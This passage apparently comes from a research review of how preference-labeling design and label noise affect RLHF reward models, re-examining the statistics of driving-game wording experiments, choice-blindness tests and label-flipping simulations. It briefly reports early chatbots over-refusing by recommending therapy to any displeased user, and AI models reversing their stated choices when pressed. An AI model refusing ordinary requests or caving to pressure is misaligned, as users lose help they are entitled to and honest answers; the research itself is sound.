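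The repeat test gives context for the 2023 study, in which human ratings and choices favored opposite responses in 34% of the pairs where both formats had a winner. In the repeat test, people who answered the same question in the same format failed to favor the same response in 32% of cases. The test is small, with a standard error of about 5 points.

### Leaving out the tie option

The studies also differ in whether annotators could call two responses equal. Wang and colleagues left this option out to discourage noncommittal answers and make annotators look for small differences. According to *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024), guidelines typically exclude ties, and no substantial preference dataset had human-labeled ties at the time. No experiment seems to have randomly assigned annotators to label with or without a tie option and then trained reward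 models on their answers.

Offering a tie option could change the fitted reward gap between two responses. Suppose 50 of 100 annotators prefer response A, 20 prefer B and 30 see no difference. If developers drop the ties, the gap is ln(50/20) = 0.92. If there is no tie option and the 30 indifferent annotators split evenly, A wins by 65 to 35 and the gap is ln(65/35) = 0.62, about a third smaller. Developers can also get 0.62 by keeping the ties and counting each as half a vote for each response, a method that *A Survey on Progress in LLM Alignment* (2025) attributes to Nakano and colleagues. They can therefore compute both gaps from a dataset with ties, but not from forced choices, which don't record who was indifferent.

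*Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024) also assumes an even split when it argues that forced choices distort the learned strength of preferences. Real annotators may not split evenly. In Wang and colleagues' data, the second response won 41.6% of comparisons and the first won 36.5%, and the second also won more of the "slightly better" judgments. People with no preference may lean toward whichever response they read last. But the helpfulness ratings favored the second response by a similar amount, so stronger models may have written more of the second responses. Showing each pair in both orders, to different annotators, would separate the two explanations.

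## Experiments on the wording of preference questions

The wording of a preference question can influence what an annotator takes "better" to mean when comparing two AI outputs. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) varied the wording of preference questions about a simple driving game, then learned reward functions from the answers. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains an AI system on people's judgments of its behavior. A reward function gives points to each move, much as a reward model scores each chatbot response. The 2026 journal version added two follow-up experiments.

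### Two ways to judge a path

In the game, a delivery vehicle moves around a grid one square at a time. Each move subtracts 1 point on ordinary road and 2 on brick. A coin adds 1 point and a roadblock subtracts 1. Reaching the goal adds 50 points, hitting a sheep subtracts 50, and either ends the game. Annotators learned these rules by driving the vehicle themselves. They then saw pairs of short paths, mostly three moves long, and chose one path from each pair.

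Because the researchers had set the points, they could calculate which path someone would choose under a given rule. They mainly compared two rules. Partial return is the sum of the points along the path, and most algorithms that learn from preferences assume that people choose by it. Regret is the number of points that the path gives up compared with the best possible driving from the same start:

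regret = V(start) − (partial return + V(end))

Here V is the highest total that the vehicle can still earn from a square.

Suppose the vehicle starts 6 moves from the goal on ordinary road, so V(start) is 50 − 6 = 44. On one path, the vehicle makes three moves away from the goal and ends on a coin, so the partial return is −3 + 1 = −2. The vehicle is now 9 moves from the goal, V(end) is 41, and the regret is 44 − (−2 + 41) = 5. On the other path, it makes three moves toward the goal. The partial return is −3, V(end) is 47, and the regret is 44 − (−3 + 47) = 0.

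Both rules use the same logistic formula as a chatbot reward model. If people choose by partial return, the probability that they pick the coin path is σ(−2 − (−3)) = σ(1), or 73%. If they choose by regret, it is σ(0 − 5), or 0.7%. An algorithm that assumes the wrong rule can misread the choices. When annotators pick the other path because it leads to the goal, an algorithm that assumes partial return will infer that the squares along it are worth more than those along the coin path.

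The two rules make the same predictions in most chatbot training. Two complete replies to the same prompt both end the task, so V(end) is zero for each. The reply with the higher return therefore has the lower regret, by the same amount. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues expect the choice of rule to matter for language models that work through many steps.

### Changing only the question

The researchers randomly assigned people recruited through Prolific to one of three questions. The control group answered "Which path do you prefer?" The second group answered "Which path has better immediate outcomes?", which the researchers hoped would bring answers closer to partial return. The third group answered "Which path reflects better decision-making?", which the researchers hoped would bring answers closer to regret. The nine people in each group judged 50 pairs of paths each, and all three groups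 judged the same pairs.

The "immediate outcomes" wording raised the share of answers that agreed with partial return from 54.8% to 65.2%, an effect the researchers report as significant but relatively small (p < 0.05). The "decision-making" wording had no detectable effect. Agreement with regret was 68.7% with this wording and 69.9% in the control group, although the paper's summary table lists the difference as a slight increase.

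People asked only which path they preferred already tended to look ahead, which left less for the "decision-making" wording to change. That wording also doesn't specify how well the vehicle will drive after the path ends, whereas regret is calculated as if it will drive perfectly. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) proposes that annotators' beliefs about an agent's abilities influence their choices. For example, someone who expects clumsy driving might prefer a path that stays away from the sheep, even if a perfect driver would lose nothing by passing close to it.

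A question about "immediate outcomes" asks something different from one about which path people "prefer", so the answers should differ. Someone who took the "immediate outcomes" question literally would nearly always choose the path with the higher partial return, but more than a third of the answers were for the other path. Perhaps some annotators counted getting closer to the goal as an immediate outcome, or didn't read the question closely. The researchers had chosen the wordings by voting among themselves, and one they rejected, "Which path would be better if the task ended after the path?", describes partial return more exactly.

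The evidence that the "immediate outcomes" wording had any effect is also weak, because the tests treat every answer as independent, although only 18 people gave the 871 answers in this comparison. If two of the nine people who saw the new wording had followed partial return perfectly, and the other seven had answered like the control group, the gap would be 10.0 points, almost the whole observed effect.

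The published shares imply a gap of 3.2 standard errors if the answers are independent. The gap falls to 2.0 standard errors if answers from the same person have a correlation of 0.03, and to 1.3 if the correlation is 0.1. With 18 people, a gap must be about 2.1 standard errors to be statistically significant. The researchers compared the groups pair by pair, but this doesn't make up for having so few people.

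A study this small could also easily miss a real effect. Assuming a correlation of 0.1, nine people per condition give an 80% chance of detecting a gap of about 23 points. Detecting a 10-point gap with the same chance would take about 46 people per condition. A permutation test, which shuffles the wording labels among the 18 people, would be a better test of the existing gap and could be run on the published answers.

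The researchers also excluded 33 of the 60 participants, either for scoring low on a quiz about the game or for preferring a path that hit a sheep to one that didn't. Exclusion rates were similar for the three wordings (50% to 59%), so the exclusions probably didn't create the gap. But the results describe only the people who understood the game best, and less attentive annotators might respond even less to a change of wording.

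### A game with an element of chance

The journal version repeats the wording experiment in a game with tunnels. A vehicle that enters a tunnel comes out of another one at random, at no cost, so a good decision can end badly. This makes it possible to separate regret from another rule, the change in expected return:

change = partial return + V(end) − V(start)

V now stands for the highest total the vehicle can achieve on average. When there is no chance involved, this rule is regret with the opposite sign.

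Suppose two vehicles each make the best available move, which is to enter the same tunnel, and each can use a tunnel only once. The exits are on average 7 moves from the goal, so V(start) is 43. One vehicle comes out 2 moves away and the other 12 moves away. Both have zero regret because both chose correctly. The change in expected return is +5 for the lucky vehicle and −5 for the unlucky one. Someone who chooses by regret would be indifferent between the two paths, while someone who chooses by the change in expected return would almost always pick the lucky one.

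The researchers kept the "prefer" and "decision-making" questions and added "Which path do you prefer to start with?", hoping it would make people consider where the vehicle ended up. Ten people answered each question. Neither the "start with" nor the "decision-making" wording had a significant effect in the intended direction. Agreement with the change in expected return was 69.4% with the "start with" wording and 67.8% in the control group. Agreement with regret was 61.2% with the "decision-making" wording and 65.9% in the control group.

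The "start with" wording did bring answers significantly closer to regret, as measured by the average logistic loss under the regret rule, although the researchers hadn't intended it to. The paper gives p < 0.05 in the main text and p < 0.01 in an appendix. The result could be chance, because this test also treats answers from the same person as independent and the researchers hadn't predicted the result. The question is also ambiguous, because "start with" could refer to the first move or to the path the annotator would try first.

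### Displaying scores and teaching the rule

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also tested two stronger interventions. In one, annotators saw either the partial return or the regret of each path on the screen, without instructions to use it, and everyone answered the question "Which shows better behavior?" In the other, annotators learned to calculate one of the two quantities, practiced choosing by it and got feedback. In a follow-up, annotators had the same lessons and then judged paths in a different game, with a spaceship and new point values.

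The table shows how often answers agreed with the rule that each intervention targeted. The last column is recalculated from the published shares, using a correlation of 0.1 between answers from the same person. The paper doesn't give the number of answers for the two follow-up experiments, so the calculation assumes about 480 per condition.

| Change | Target rule | People (changed / control) | Control | Changed | Gap in standard errors |
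|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Displayed numbers | Partial return | 64 / 50 | 48.6% | 75.3% | 8.5 |
| Displayed numbers | Regret | 65 / 50 | 55.9% | 75.8% | 6.4 |
| Lessons | Partial return | 10 / 10 | 53.7% | 75.5% | 3.0 |
| Lessons | Regret | 10 / 10 | 68.8% | 75.4% | 1.0 |
| Lessons, then a new game | Partial return | 10 / 10 | 60.0% | 86.3% | 4.0 |
| Lessons, then a new game | Regret | 10 / 10 | 72.9% | 72.6% | 0.0 |
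| Wording | Partial return | 9 / 9 | 54.8% | 65.2% | 1.3 |
| Wording | Regret | 9 / 9 | 69.9% | 68.7% | −0.2 |
| Wording, with tunnels | Change in expected return | 10 / 10 | 67.8% | 69.4% | 0.2 |
| Wording, with tunnels | Regret | 10 / 10 | 65.9% | 61.2% | −0.6 |

Displaying numbers and teaching partial return had much larger effects than changing the question. The effect of teaching regret is uncertain even in the original game, though the paper reports it as significant (p < 0.01). The researchers suspect that calculating regret and then learning a new game tired the annotators. In that experiment, annotators who had learned regret found it harder to focus than those who had learned partial return, but they rated the difficulty at only 2.4 on a scale from 1 to 7, compared with 1.2.

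Annotators who had taken the lessons on partial return answered "which path has the highest score so far?", while the control group answered "Which path do you prefer?" Part of the 22-point gain may therefore come from the wording. Testing a group that saw the precise question without the lessons would show how much. If the precise question produced most of the gain, the weak result for "immediate outcomes" would be due to a vague question rather than a general limit on what wording can do.

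In the experiment with displayed numbers, the control group probably judged a smaller share of easy pairs than the other groups. The researchers collected answers in two rounds, and the second used pairs in which one path ended the game early. Such pairs are probably easier, since nearly everyone prefers reaching the goal and avoiding the sheep. They accounted for 46% of the answers from people who saw partial returns and 41% from those who saw regret, but only 21% in the control group. If the published agreement rates cover both rounds, this difference may explain some of the gap between the groups.

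The published p-values for these agreement rates also don't match the percentages. Lessons in partial return raised agreement in the new game by 26 percentage points. If the answers are independent, that is nearly 10 standard errors, yet the paper reports p = 0.049. The tests may have used different counts from those in the tables.

### Learning rewards from the answers

The researchers next tested whether the interventions helped an algorithm recover the game's point values. The algorithm received only the annotators' choices and fitted a value for each feature, such as a coin or a brick square. The researchers then calculated the best way to drive under the learned values and scored that driving by the real values. A score of 0 meant the driving was no better than random, and 1 meant it was perfect. They counted any score above 0.9 as near-optimal.

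They split each set of answers into training sets of various sizes, repeated this with ten random shuffles, and plotted how often the result was near-optimal. In the original game, when the algorithm assumed the matching rule, both new wordings produced near-optimal driving more often than the control question did. In the game with tunnels, the "start with" wording also helped. The "decision-making" wording helped with larger training sets but made no difference or gave worse results with smaller ones.

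The researchers judged these results from the curves, without a formal test. The ten shuffles all reuse answers from the same nine or ten people, so they can't show whether another group would produce the same curves. The "decision-making" wording improved reward learning in the original game even though it didn't make answers agree more with regret. Lessons in regret did the same in the spaceship game. Either the improvements are due to chance, or the wording and the lessons changed a few answers that strongly affect what the algorithm learns but barely affect overall agreement.

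In one case, agreement rose but reward learning got worse. Teaching people about partial return raised their agreement with that rule by 22 percentage points, but the algorithm that assumed partial return then performed poorly. The researchers attribute this to the choice of paths people compared. Adding 2 points to every move raises the total of any three-move path by 6, so comparing two such paths can't show whether the learned values are all 2 points too high. If they are, each move on ordinary road adds 1 point instead of subtracting 1, and the vehicle scores highest by driving around forever. Only comparisons between paths of different lengths can correct this error, and just 72 of the 500 pairs included a path that ended early.

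Adding 50 artificial comparisons of this kind improved the results, which supports the researchers' explanation. A developer could therefore word the question well and still learn bad rewards from poorly chosen items.

The first version of the paper also reports that, with larger training sets, the algorithm that assumed partial return did best on answers from annotators who had learned regret. So a mismatch between the annotators' rule and the algorithm's doesn't always hurt. The journal version concludes that all the training interventions improved reward learning, but its summary table lists the lessons in partial return as making it worse.

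### Steering answers or measuring preferences

Survey researchers would normally object to choosing a question to make the answers fit the analyst's formula. If people naturally judge a path by where it leads, asking them about immediate outcomes replaces that judgment with one that is easier to model. The answers can then fit the formula better without being a better measure of what people prefer.

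Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues reply that they try to change only how people use their values to answer, not the values themselves. In the game, the values are the points for coins, sheep and so on. "Which path scored more?" and "Which path wasted less?" both have correct answers that follow from the same points, and an algorithm can in principle learn the points from either, as long as it assumes the question people were answering. They add that any formula will describe people's natural choices imperfectly, and that even a perfect one might be too hard to compute with or need too much data.

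This answer works well for the game because the researchers told annotators how many points each outcome was worth and could check what the algorithm learned. Kind or honest chatbot responses have no such list of points, so a developer who changed the question couldn't easily tell whether annotators were expressing the same values differently or applying different ones.

Even in the game, people didn't fully accept the rule they had learned. They rated how often they agreed with it on a scale from 1 (never) to 7 (always). Those who had learned partial return averaged 4.2, and those who had learned regret averaged 6.3. Some people evidently answered by the rule rather than by their own view.

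The researchers also consider whether the interventions simply taught people the game better. They argue that one group's answers would then fit both rules best, whereas each group's answers fitted its own rule best. This is good evidence that better understanding is not the whole explanation. It may still be part of the explanation, because the researchers excluded 9 of 19 people in the control group for failing the checks, but only 1 of 11 in the group that had learned regret.

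In *Helpful, Harmless, Honest?*, D'Alonzo, Kreuter and Booth (2026) point out that chatbot developers already instruct raters on how to interpret "good" behavior before they start. (Booth also worked on the driving-game study.) D'Alonzo and colleagues argue that current practice falls short of survey standards, including on whether the questions measure what they should, and call for much more openness about it. By that standard, a developer may choose a question to suit an algorithm, but should publish the wording and explain why the answers are worth learning from.

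### "Like", "prefer", "helpful" and "harmless"

There is much less evidence about the wording of questions on chatbot responses. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) mainly analyzes existing datasets, but an appendix describes a survey of 15 people. One of its examples pairs the same chatbot reply with two questions, "How much do you like this answer?" and "How much do you prefer this response?" The second question is odd for a single reply, since preferring something normally requires an alternative.

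The paper gives no separate result for "like" and "prefer". Its figures come from two pairs of prompts that people rated for harm from 1 to 100. The published example used the same question with two different prompts. One asked how a security researcher would look for weaknesses in an app "without exploiting them", and the other asked for "detailed steps" to do so. The researchers treat the prompts as equivalent, but detailed steps could be more useful to an attacker, so different ratings may be correct.

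The average rating shifted by 17.7 points between the two versions, with a standard deviation of 11.5, and the shift was significant for one of the two pairs (p = 0.025). Two of the 15 participants (about 13%) changed a rating by 15 points or more. These figures can't all be right if the standard deviation describes the spread between the two pairs, because one pair must have shifted by at least 25.8 points. Even if two people had moved the full length of the scale and the other 13 had each moved 14 points in the same direction, the average shift would be only 25.3 points.

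The choice between "helpful" and "harmless" probably matters more than the choice between "like" and "prefer", because a response can be helpful without being harmless, and vice versa. *Helpful or Safe?* offers indirect evidence from AI models. It used other reward models to rescore 500 random pairs of responses from UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset. Two general-purpose models agreed with the existing labels on 73.0% and 74.6% of pairs, while a model trained to judge safety agreed on 45.2%.

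The safety scorer agreed with the existing labels slightly less often than the 50% expected by chance (p = 0.033), so its judgments were almost unrelated to those labels rather than the opposite of them. This may be because neither response was dangerous in most pairs, which would leave little difference in safety to score. The scorers also learned from different data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the criterion and can't show how much people would change their answers if a developer replaced one word with the other.

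*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reports on models trained with separate human preference data for helpfulness and harmlessness. Some early models gave exaggerated responses to anything remotely sensitive, such as recommending therapy to users who expressed any displeasure. The researchers think training had put too much weight on harmlessness and too little on helpfulness, and they partly fixed the problem by using more helpfulness prompts. The two datasets used different prompts as well as different criteria, so this isn't a test of wording either.

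The word "helpful" may also mean informative to one annotator, emotionally supportive to another and actionable to a third, as Ghafouri and colleagues suggest. Asking people the same question twice wouldn't reveal this, because each could apply their own meaning consistently.

Some developers try to define helpfulness in the instructions. The guidelines for *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) tell annotators to rate helpfulness from 0 to 3 without considering safety or morality, so a clear and complete answer to a dangerous request can score highly. Without that instruction, some annotators would probably score a refusal higher. A direct test would show everyone the same responses and randomly assign each person one of four questions: which is "more helpful", which is "more helpful" ignoring safety, which is "less harmful", or which is "better". Comparing reward models trained on each set of answers would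 then show how much the wording changes what a chatbot learns.

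## What simulations and existing preference datasets add

Few experiments have varied the design of a labeling task and then trained a reward model on people's answers. The driving-game study did, but with only nine or ten people per wording. Researchers can get some indirect evidence by flipping labels on purpose and measuring how much worse the reward model performs, or by searching existing datasets for items that people judge inconsistently. Neither method measures how many labels would change under a different design, so applying the results to task design requires an assumption about what kind of label changes a design causes.

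### Swapping a response after the choice

*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) reports a human experiment and a simulation. Both use HH-RLHF, a dataset of about 169,000 pairs of chatbot responses that Anthropic published with its 2022 work on helpful and harmless assistants.

In the human experiment, 50 people from Prolific each chose the better response in 20 pairs. After half of their choices, a new page showed the response they had picked and asked them to explain why it was better. On four of these pages, the website secretly showed the other response. People objected to only 18 of the 200 swaps, so 91% went undetected, an effect psychologists call choice blindness.

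A preference label records a person's click, and each person clicked before the swap. Someone can choose a response for good reasons and still not notice that the next page shows a different one, so the result doesn't mean that 91% of preference labels are wrong.

The 91% figure may also overstate how often people were blind to the swap. In 69 of the 200 cases, the explanation described the response the person had originally chosen. In another 71, it was too vague to link to either response ("Good response. I like it"). Only 42 explanations, or 21%, referred to something specific in the swapped response. A swap counted as detected only if the person explicitly mentioned it, so someone who assumed the website had a glitch and described their original choice counted as blind. Nine people who had never objected described the swap in a questionnaire afterwards.

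The experiment suggests that asking annotators to explain their choices is a poor way to catch recording errors. Wu mentions one such error, a scoring bug in UltraFeedback, where the corrected ratings favored a different response in nearly half of the examples.

Participants agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56.1% of the time, when guessing would give 50%, and this result is more relevant to label quality. Anthropic's researchers had agreed with their annotators about 63% of the time, from which Wu infers that 10% to 15% of the labels are noise. That estimate seems too low. If two people independently pick the worse response with probability e, they agree with probability (1 − e)² + e². An error rate of 15% would give 74.5% agreement, and 63% agreement implies an error rate of about 25%. This calculation assumes that one response in every pair is better, which may not be true.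 *Beyond the Safety Bundle* (2024), an audit of the same dataset, also found quality problems.

Wu tested 15 AI models in a similar way, by calmly telling each model that it had preferred the response it had rejected. Nine models accepted this in at most 1.5% of cases, and the other six in 4.1% to 33.0%. When the experimenter instead described the choice correctly but called the other response much better and asked the model to reconsider, the median model switched in 91.4% of cases. This second result is closer to an instrument effect, because a follow-up question like that would change the final label.

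### Flipping labels at random

For the simulation, Wu trained reward models on HH-RLHF after reversing the labels of a random 0%, 10%, 20%, 30% or 50% of the training pairs. At 50%, the labels carry no information. Wu did not change the test labels. Some of the reward models used DeBERTa-v3-base, which has 86 million parameters, and others used Gemma-2-2B, which has 2 billion.

The reward margin is the average score of the chosen responses minus the average score of the rejected ones. In the curves Wu fitted to the results, the margin halves when 16.3% of labels are flipped for DeBERTa and 32.6% for Gemma. Accuracy on the test pairs changed much less. The table gives the results for DeBERTa.

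| Training labels flipped | Drop in accuracy (points) | Test pairs with a different winner than under the clean model |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 | 11.3% |
| 30% | 4.5 | 20.4% |
| 50% | 17.4 | 43.7% |

Wu concludes that accuracy doesn't reflect the damage, but a smaller gap between the fitted scores of two responses isn't necessarily harmful. Random errors shrink this gap without reversing it. If 80% of annotators prefer response A, randomly flipping 22% of the labels halves the gap. Halving every score wouldn't change which response best-of-n selection returns. When developers use the scores to train a chatbot, they usually add a penalty for moving too far from the original model. Halving the scores makes this penalty relatively stronger, but developers can compensate by weakening it.

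Accuracy also fell at some of the flip rates that halved the margin, although Wu describes it as "virtually unchanged" in the abstract. The DeBERTa model trained on unflipped labels was right on about 67% of test pairs, 17 points better than guessing. Flipping 30% of the labels lowered accuracy by 4.5 points, about a quarter of that advantage.

With 10% of labels flipped, accuracy barely changed, but many individual results did. The last column of the table shows that about 6.1% of test pairs went from right to wrong and 5.2% from wrong to right. Some of these changes may be due to randomness in training, but Wu doesn't report how many results would change from that alone.

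Other simulations found that reward models tolerate considerable random noise. Wu cites *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, by Shen, Sharma and Qin, as finding that reward models are robust when fewer than 30% to 40% of labels are flipped. In *PaTaRM* (2025), a standard reward model fell to chance when half of the labels were flipped, as expected, since labels flipped at that rate carry no information about preferences.

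### Flipping close pairs or clear ones

Wu also trained models after flipping the labels on 30% of pairs, chosen by margin. Flipping the pairs with the largest margins left the reward signal largely intact, while flipping those with the smallest margins nearly destroyed it in both DeBERTa and Gemma. For DeBERTa, flipping the smallest-margin pairs changed the winner in 40% of test pairs, compared with 23% for the largest-margin pairs.

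One would expect the opposite, because flipping the labels of clear pairs should make more labels wrong than flipping those of close pairs. Suppose the label marks the better response in 55% of 30 close pairs, 70% of 40 middling pairs and 90% of 30 clear pairs. On average, 71.5 of the 100 labels are then right. Flipping the close pairs lowers this to 68.5, while flipping the clear pairs lowers it to 47.5, below the 50 expected from guessing.

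Wu's explanation is that close pairs contribute most to what a reward model learns. A pair that the model already gets right by a wide margin does have little influence on training. But if someone flips its label, the model gets it wrong by the same margin, and the pair has almost twice as much influence on the scores as a close one.

The paper doesn't explain how Wu measured the margins of the training pairs. The results would make sense if the two conditions had been mislabeled, perhaps because of a sorting error. Wu offers the code on request, so another researcher could check this. Until someone does, the claim that close pairs matter most is too uncertain to rely on.

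In a simulation, Afsharrad and colleagues compared random labels with "shift" noise, which presumably moves an answer to a neighboring option, such as from "much better" to "better". A one-step move can reverse only a slight preference. RewardBench accuracy was 84.3% without noise and stayed between 80.8% and 84.6% at every level of shift noise. It fell to 75.7% when they applied random noise to half of the labels.

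*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) describes a test with the noise that the logistic model implies, which falls mainly on close pairs. The noise changed 33.6% of 300,000 labels, but the results followed the same scaling trend slightly less tightly. Under this noise, evenly matched pairs get random labels, whereas Wu reversed the label on every close pair. Wu's test is much harsher, and it's hard to think of a labeling screen that would have that effect.

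### Selecting responses with a damaged reward model

Wu then used the reward models for best-of-n selection. A small language model, Gemma-3n-E4B, generated 64 responses to each of 200 prompts, and each reward model selected the response it scored highest. Wu measured the gain from selection using the scores of the reward model trained on clean labels. The gain was 0.335 when that model selected the responses, shrank as the flip rate rose, and disappeared at 50%.

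Even the reward model trained on 50% flipped labels gave higher scores to the responses it selected when it had more candidates to choose from. Wu calls this an illusion of optimization. It would happen even with random scores, because the highest of 64 random numbers is on average higher than the highest of 8. Still, it is a useful warning against evaluating a reward model by the scores of the responses it selects.

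Because no person judged the selected responses, the experiment measures how far the damaged models depart from the clean one, which is itself wrong about many pairs. It shows that label errors can make selection worse by that standard, but not how much worse people would find the responses.

### Which flips resemble an instrument effect?

As with tweets, changing the instrument probably affects close items most. If a wording added 0.3 to the log-odds of choosing the longer response, that response's share of choices would rise from 50% to 57% in an evenly matched pair, but only from 95% to 96% in one where it was already the clear favorite.

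Ratings from Ghafouri and colleagues offer some evidence about which items change. They looked for cases where one person had rated, on a scale from 0 to 100, the harmfulness of two prompts with nearly the same meaning. They judged three pairs of prompts to be equivalent.

| Subject of the two prompts | People whose ratings differed by more than 30 points | Average ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 5.0% | 6.2 and 6.2 |
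| Finding weaknesses in an app | 22.2% | 48.2 and 49.3 |
| Overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems | 24.2% | 79.6 and 64.7 |

Ratings of the plainly harmless prompts were stable. Many people changed their ratings of the app prompts, but the changes nearly cancelled out, as random noise would. The reactor ratings mostly moved in one direction. Some of that movement may be justified, because one prompt was a request for steps that involve "ignoring alarms" and the other was a request for a plan to "maximize reactor power output". Three pairs is also a very small sample. Nobody rated the same prompt twice, so there is no measure of how much people's ratings vary when the prompt stays the same.

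Earlier results also suggest that labels for close items are unstable. Most disagreements between ratings and pairwise choices involved a tie in one format, and definitions of media bias mattered most for articles with middling ratings. Labels for other items can be unstable too. In PRISM, another dataset that Ghafouri and colleagues studied, one person scored the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. People may have no stable opinion about a reply that gives them nothing to judge.

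Instrument effects also differ from random noise in that collecting more labels won't remove them, because everyone who uses the same screen is exposed to the same influence. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) makes a similar argument about annotators under stress, whose judgments might all shift in one direction. The paper proposes a hypothesis and has no data on annotators.

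The most relevant simulations are therefore those in which flips depend on a feature of the response. *Learning Where It Matters* (2026) flipped labels in HH-RLHF according to length, which made shorter responses look better. It then trained chatbots with direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from preferences without a separate reward model, and with a variant designed to correct for noisy labels. The variant did worse than plain DPO when 20% or more of the labels were flipped. The chance of a flip also depended on the item in *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025), and accuracy fell sharply for all the existing methods as flips became more common.

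These tests support the concern that a consistent bias can cause methods built for random noise to fail. But the researchers chose the direction and number of the flips, so whether any real labeling screen favors short responses, and by how much, still has to be measured.

### Removing inconsistent annotators

Ghafouri and colleagues also tested the effect of leaving out inconsistent annotators. Their data came from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 people rated the harmfulness of the same 150 prompts from 0 to 100. Ghafouri and colleagues report that filtering changed the majority verdict for 18.6% of prompts and moved mean ratings by 13.2 points.

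They sorted the prompts into themes, such as child harm or privacy. For each person and each theme with at least five prompts, they calculated

inconsistency = variance of the person's ratings within the theme / expected variance of equally many of the person's ratings drawn at random

A ratio near 1 means that someone's ratings of prompts on one topic, such as privacy, vary as much as their ratings of unrelated prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues treat this as a sign of weak or absent preferences.

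But prompts on one theme can differ greatly in how harmful they are. Li and colleagues deliberately created such differences by having an AI model write versions of each request that ranged from benign to clearly harmful. Suppose five prompts about child safety really do range from harmless to dangerous, and a careful annotator rates them 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90, for a variance of 800. Another annotator, alarmed by the subject, rates them 85, 90, 90, 90 and 95, for a variance of 10. If both have an expected variance of 900, their ratios are 0.89 and 0.01, and the careful annotator looks far less consistent.

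This could also explain why people with low ratios gave harsher ratings. Someone who rates everything on a dangerous theme near 100 will have a high average and little variance within that theme. The researchers interpret the pattern as evidence that unstable judgments are more permissive, but it may partly reflect two styles of rating.

The 13.2-point figure is the difference between the more consistent half of annotators and the less consistent half. Removing the less consistent half would raise the overall average by only about half as much, or 6.6 points.

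The 18.6% figure comes from simulated panels of five annotators, which called a prompt harmful if most of their ratings were above 50. Panels from the consistent half reached a different verdict than panels from the full group on 17 of the 150 prompts (11.3%), and panels from the inconsistent half did so on 11. The 18.6% seems to be the sum of the two, since 28 of 150 is 18.7%. Only the 11.3% describes the effect of removing inconsistent annotators. It would probably be lower for ordinary prompts, since Li and colleagues deliberately chose many borderline ones.

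Filtering annotators is also very different from changing the instrument. All 100 annotators answered the same question on the same scale. Removing some of them changes whose answers count, while a new question could change everyone's answers. If a confusing question lowered all of a person's ratings by 10 points, the variances and the inconsistency ratio would stay the same, so the filter would keep that person's ratings, including the error.

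Ghafouri and colleagues themselves varied the wording only in their 15-person survey. They acknowledge that nobody yet knows whether filtering by inconsistency improves a reward model.

### What developers disclose

Outsiders know little about the labeling tasks behind current chatbots. D'Alonzo and colleagues studied how OpenAI selects raters and what it tells them, using the company's technical reports, system cards (documents that describe a model and its safety tests) and product documentation from 2017 onward. They conclude that current disclosure is insufficient for evaluating whether deployed systems reflect a range of values. They also say developers filter out or merge disagreements between raters and don't adequately define the population that the raters represent.

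Developers have published some details of their labeling procedures in the past. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: Whose Culture, Whose Values, Whose Perspectives?* (2024) reproduces parts of a procedure that appears to be the one for InstructGPT, OpenAI's 2022 predecessor to ChatGPT. In that procedure, the company screened labelers on how well they recognized sensitive content and how consistently they compared responses. Labelers then rated each output from 1 to 7 and marked whether it contained, for example, violent or sexual content. The online textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* includes a picture of the interface from Anthropic's early work and describes the effects of subtle interface changes as not well studied.

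With materials like these, a researcher can recruit new annotators and test another version of the question. But old instructions may have little in common with current ones. OpenAI also publishes a Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. Interconnects' *OpenAI’s Model (behavior) Spec, RLHF transparency, personalization questions* notes that some of the default behaviors in it, such as asking clarifying questions, seem to come from training. Outsiders can learn from the Model Spec what the company wants from its models, but not which questions its annotators answered.

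Disclosure doesn't seem to be improving overall. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) notes that every company in the 2023 edition was opaque about data labor. Between 2024 and 2025, total scores fell by 14 points for OpenAI, 5 for Anthropic and 29 for Meta. The totals also cover many other subjects, so they can't show whether companies now disclose less about annotation.

Published preference datasets can reveal only some effects of task design. According to Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, these datasets usually contain the prompts, responses and choices, and often timestamps, but not always an ID for each annotator. They rarely record what annotators had seen before, how long they had worked or how the company assigned tasks. With IDs and timestamps, an outsider could look for drift during a session. If the dataset also records which response appeared first, the outsider could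 test whether annotators favored one position. But if all annotators used the same wording and layout, no analysis of their labels can reveal what they would have chosen with a different wording or layout.

Studying the finished model doesn't solve this problem either. In *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models*, a post on OpenAI's alignment blog, Sodhi, Li and colleagues (2026) write that reward models can pick up labeling artifacts and unintended biases. They developed a method that turns a reward model into a readable list of criteria. Such a list might show that long answers score higher, but not whether this is because annotators prefer long answers, the instructions told them to reward detail, or the screen made short answers look incomplete.

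## How large the effects are and how far they have been replicated

Nearly all the experiments on human labels so far used text. Two studies from other research groups used images, so they help show whether task design matters beyond tweets and chatbot replies.

### Two studies with images

Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023), in *Judging facts, judging norms*, asked Mechanical Turk workers about photographs of clothing, meals and dogs, and about online comments. For each subject, the researchers wrote a rule, such as a school meal policy, that an item could break by having any of three features. In the factual condition, workers did not see the rule. They answered yes or no to whether each feature was present, and the researchers counted any yes as a violation. In the rule condition, workers read the rule, said whether the item broke it, then selected the features that justified their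 answer. Each of the four sets had 2,000 items, and 20 workers judged each item in each condition.

In all four datasets, labelers' answers implied more violations when they judged facts than when they judged violations directly. The gap averaged 15 to 20 percentage points for meals and dogs and less than 8 for clothing and comments. Balagopalan and colleagues conclude that judging a fact differs from judging a violation, and that people are more lenient in close cases when they judge whether a rule was broken.

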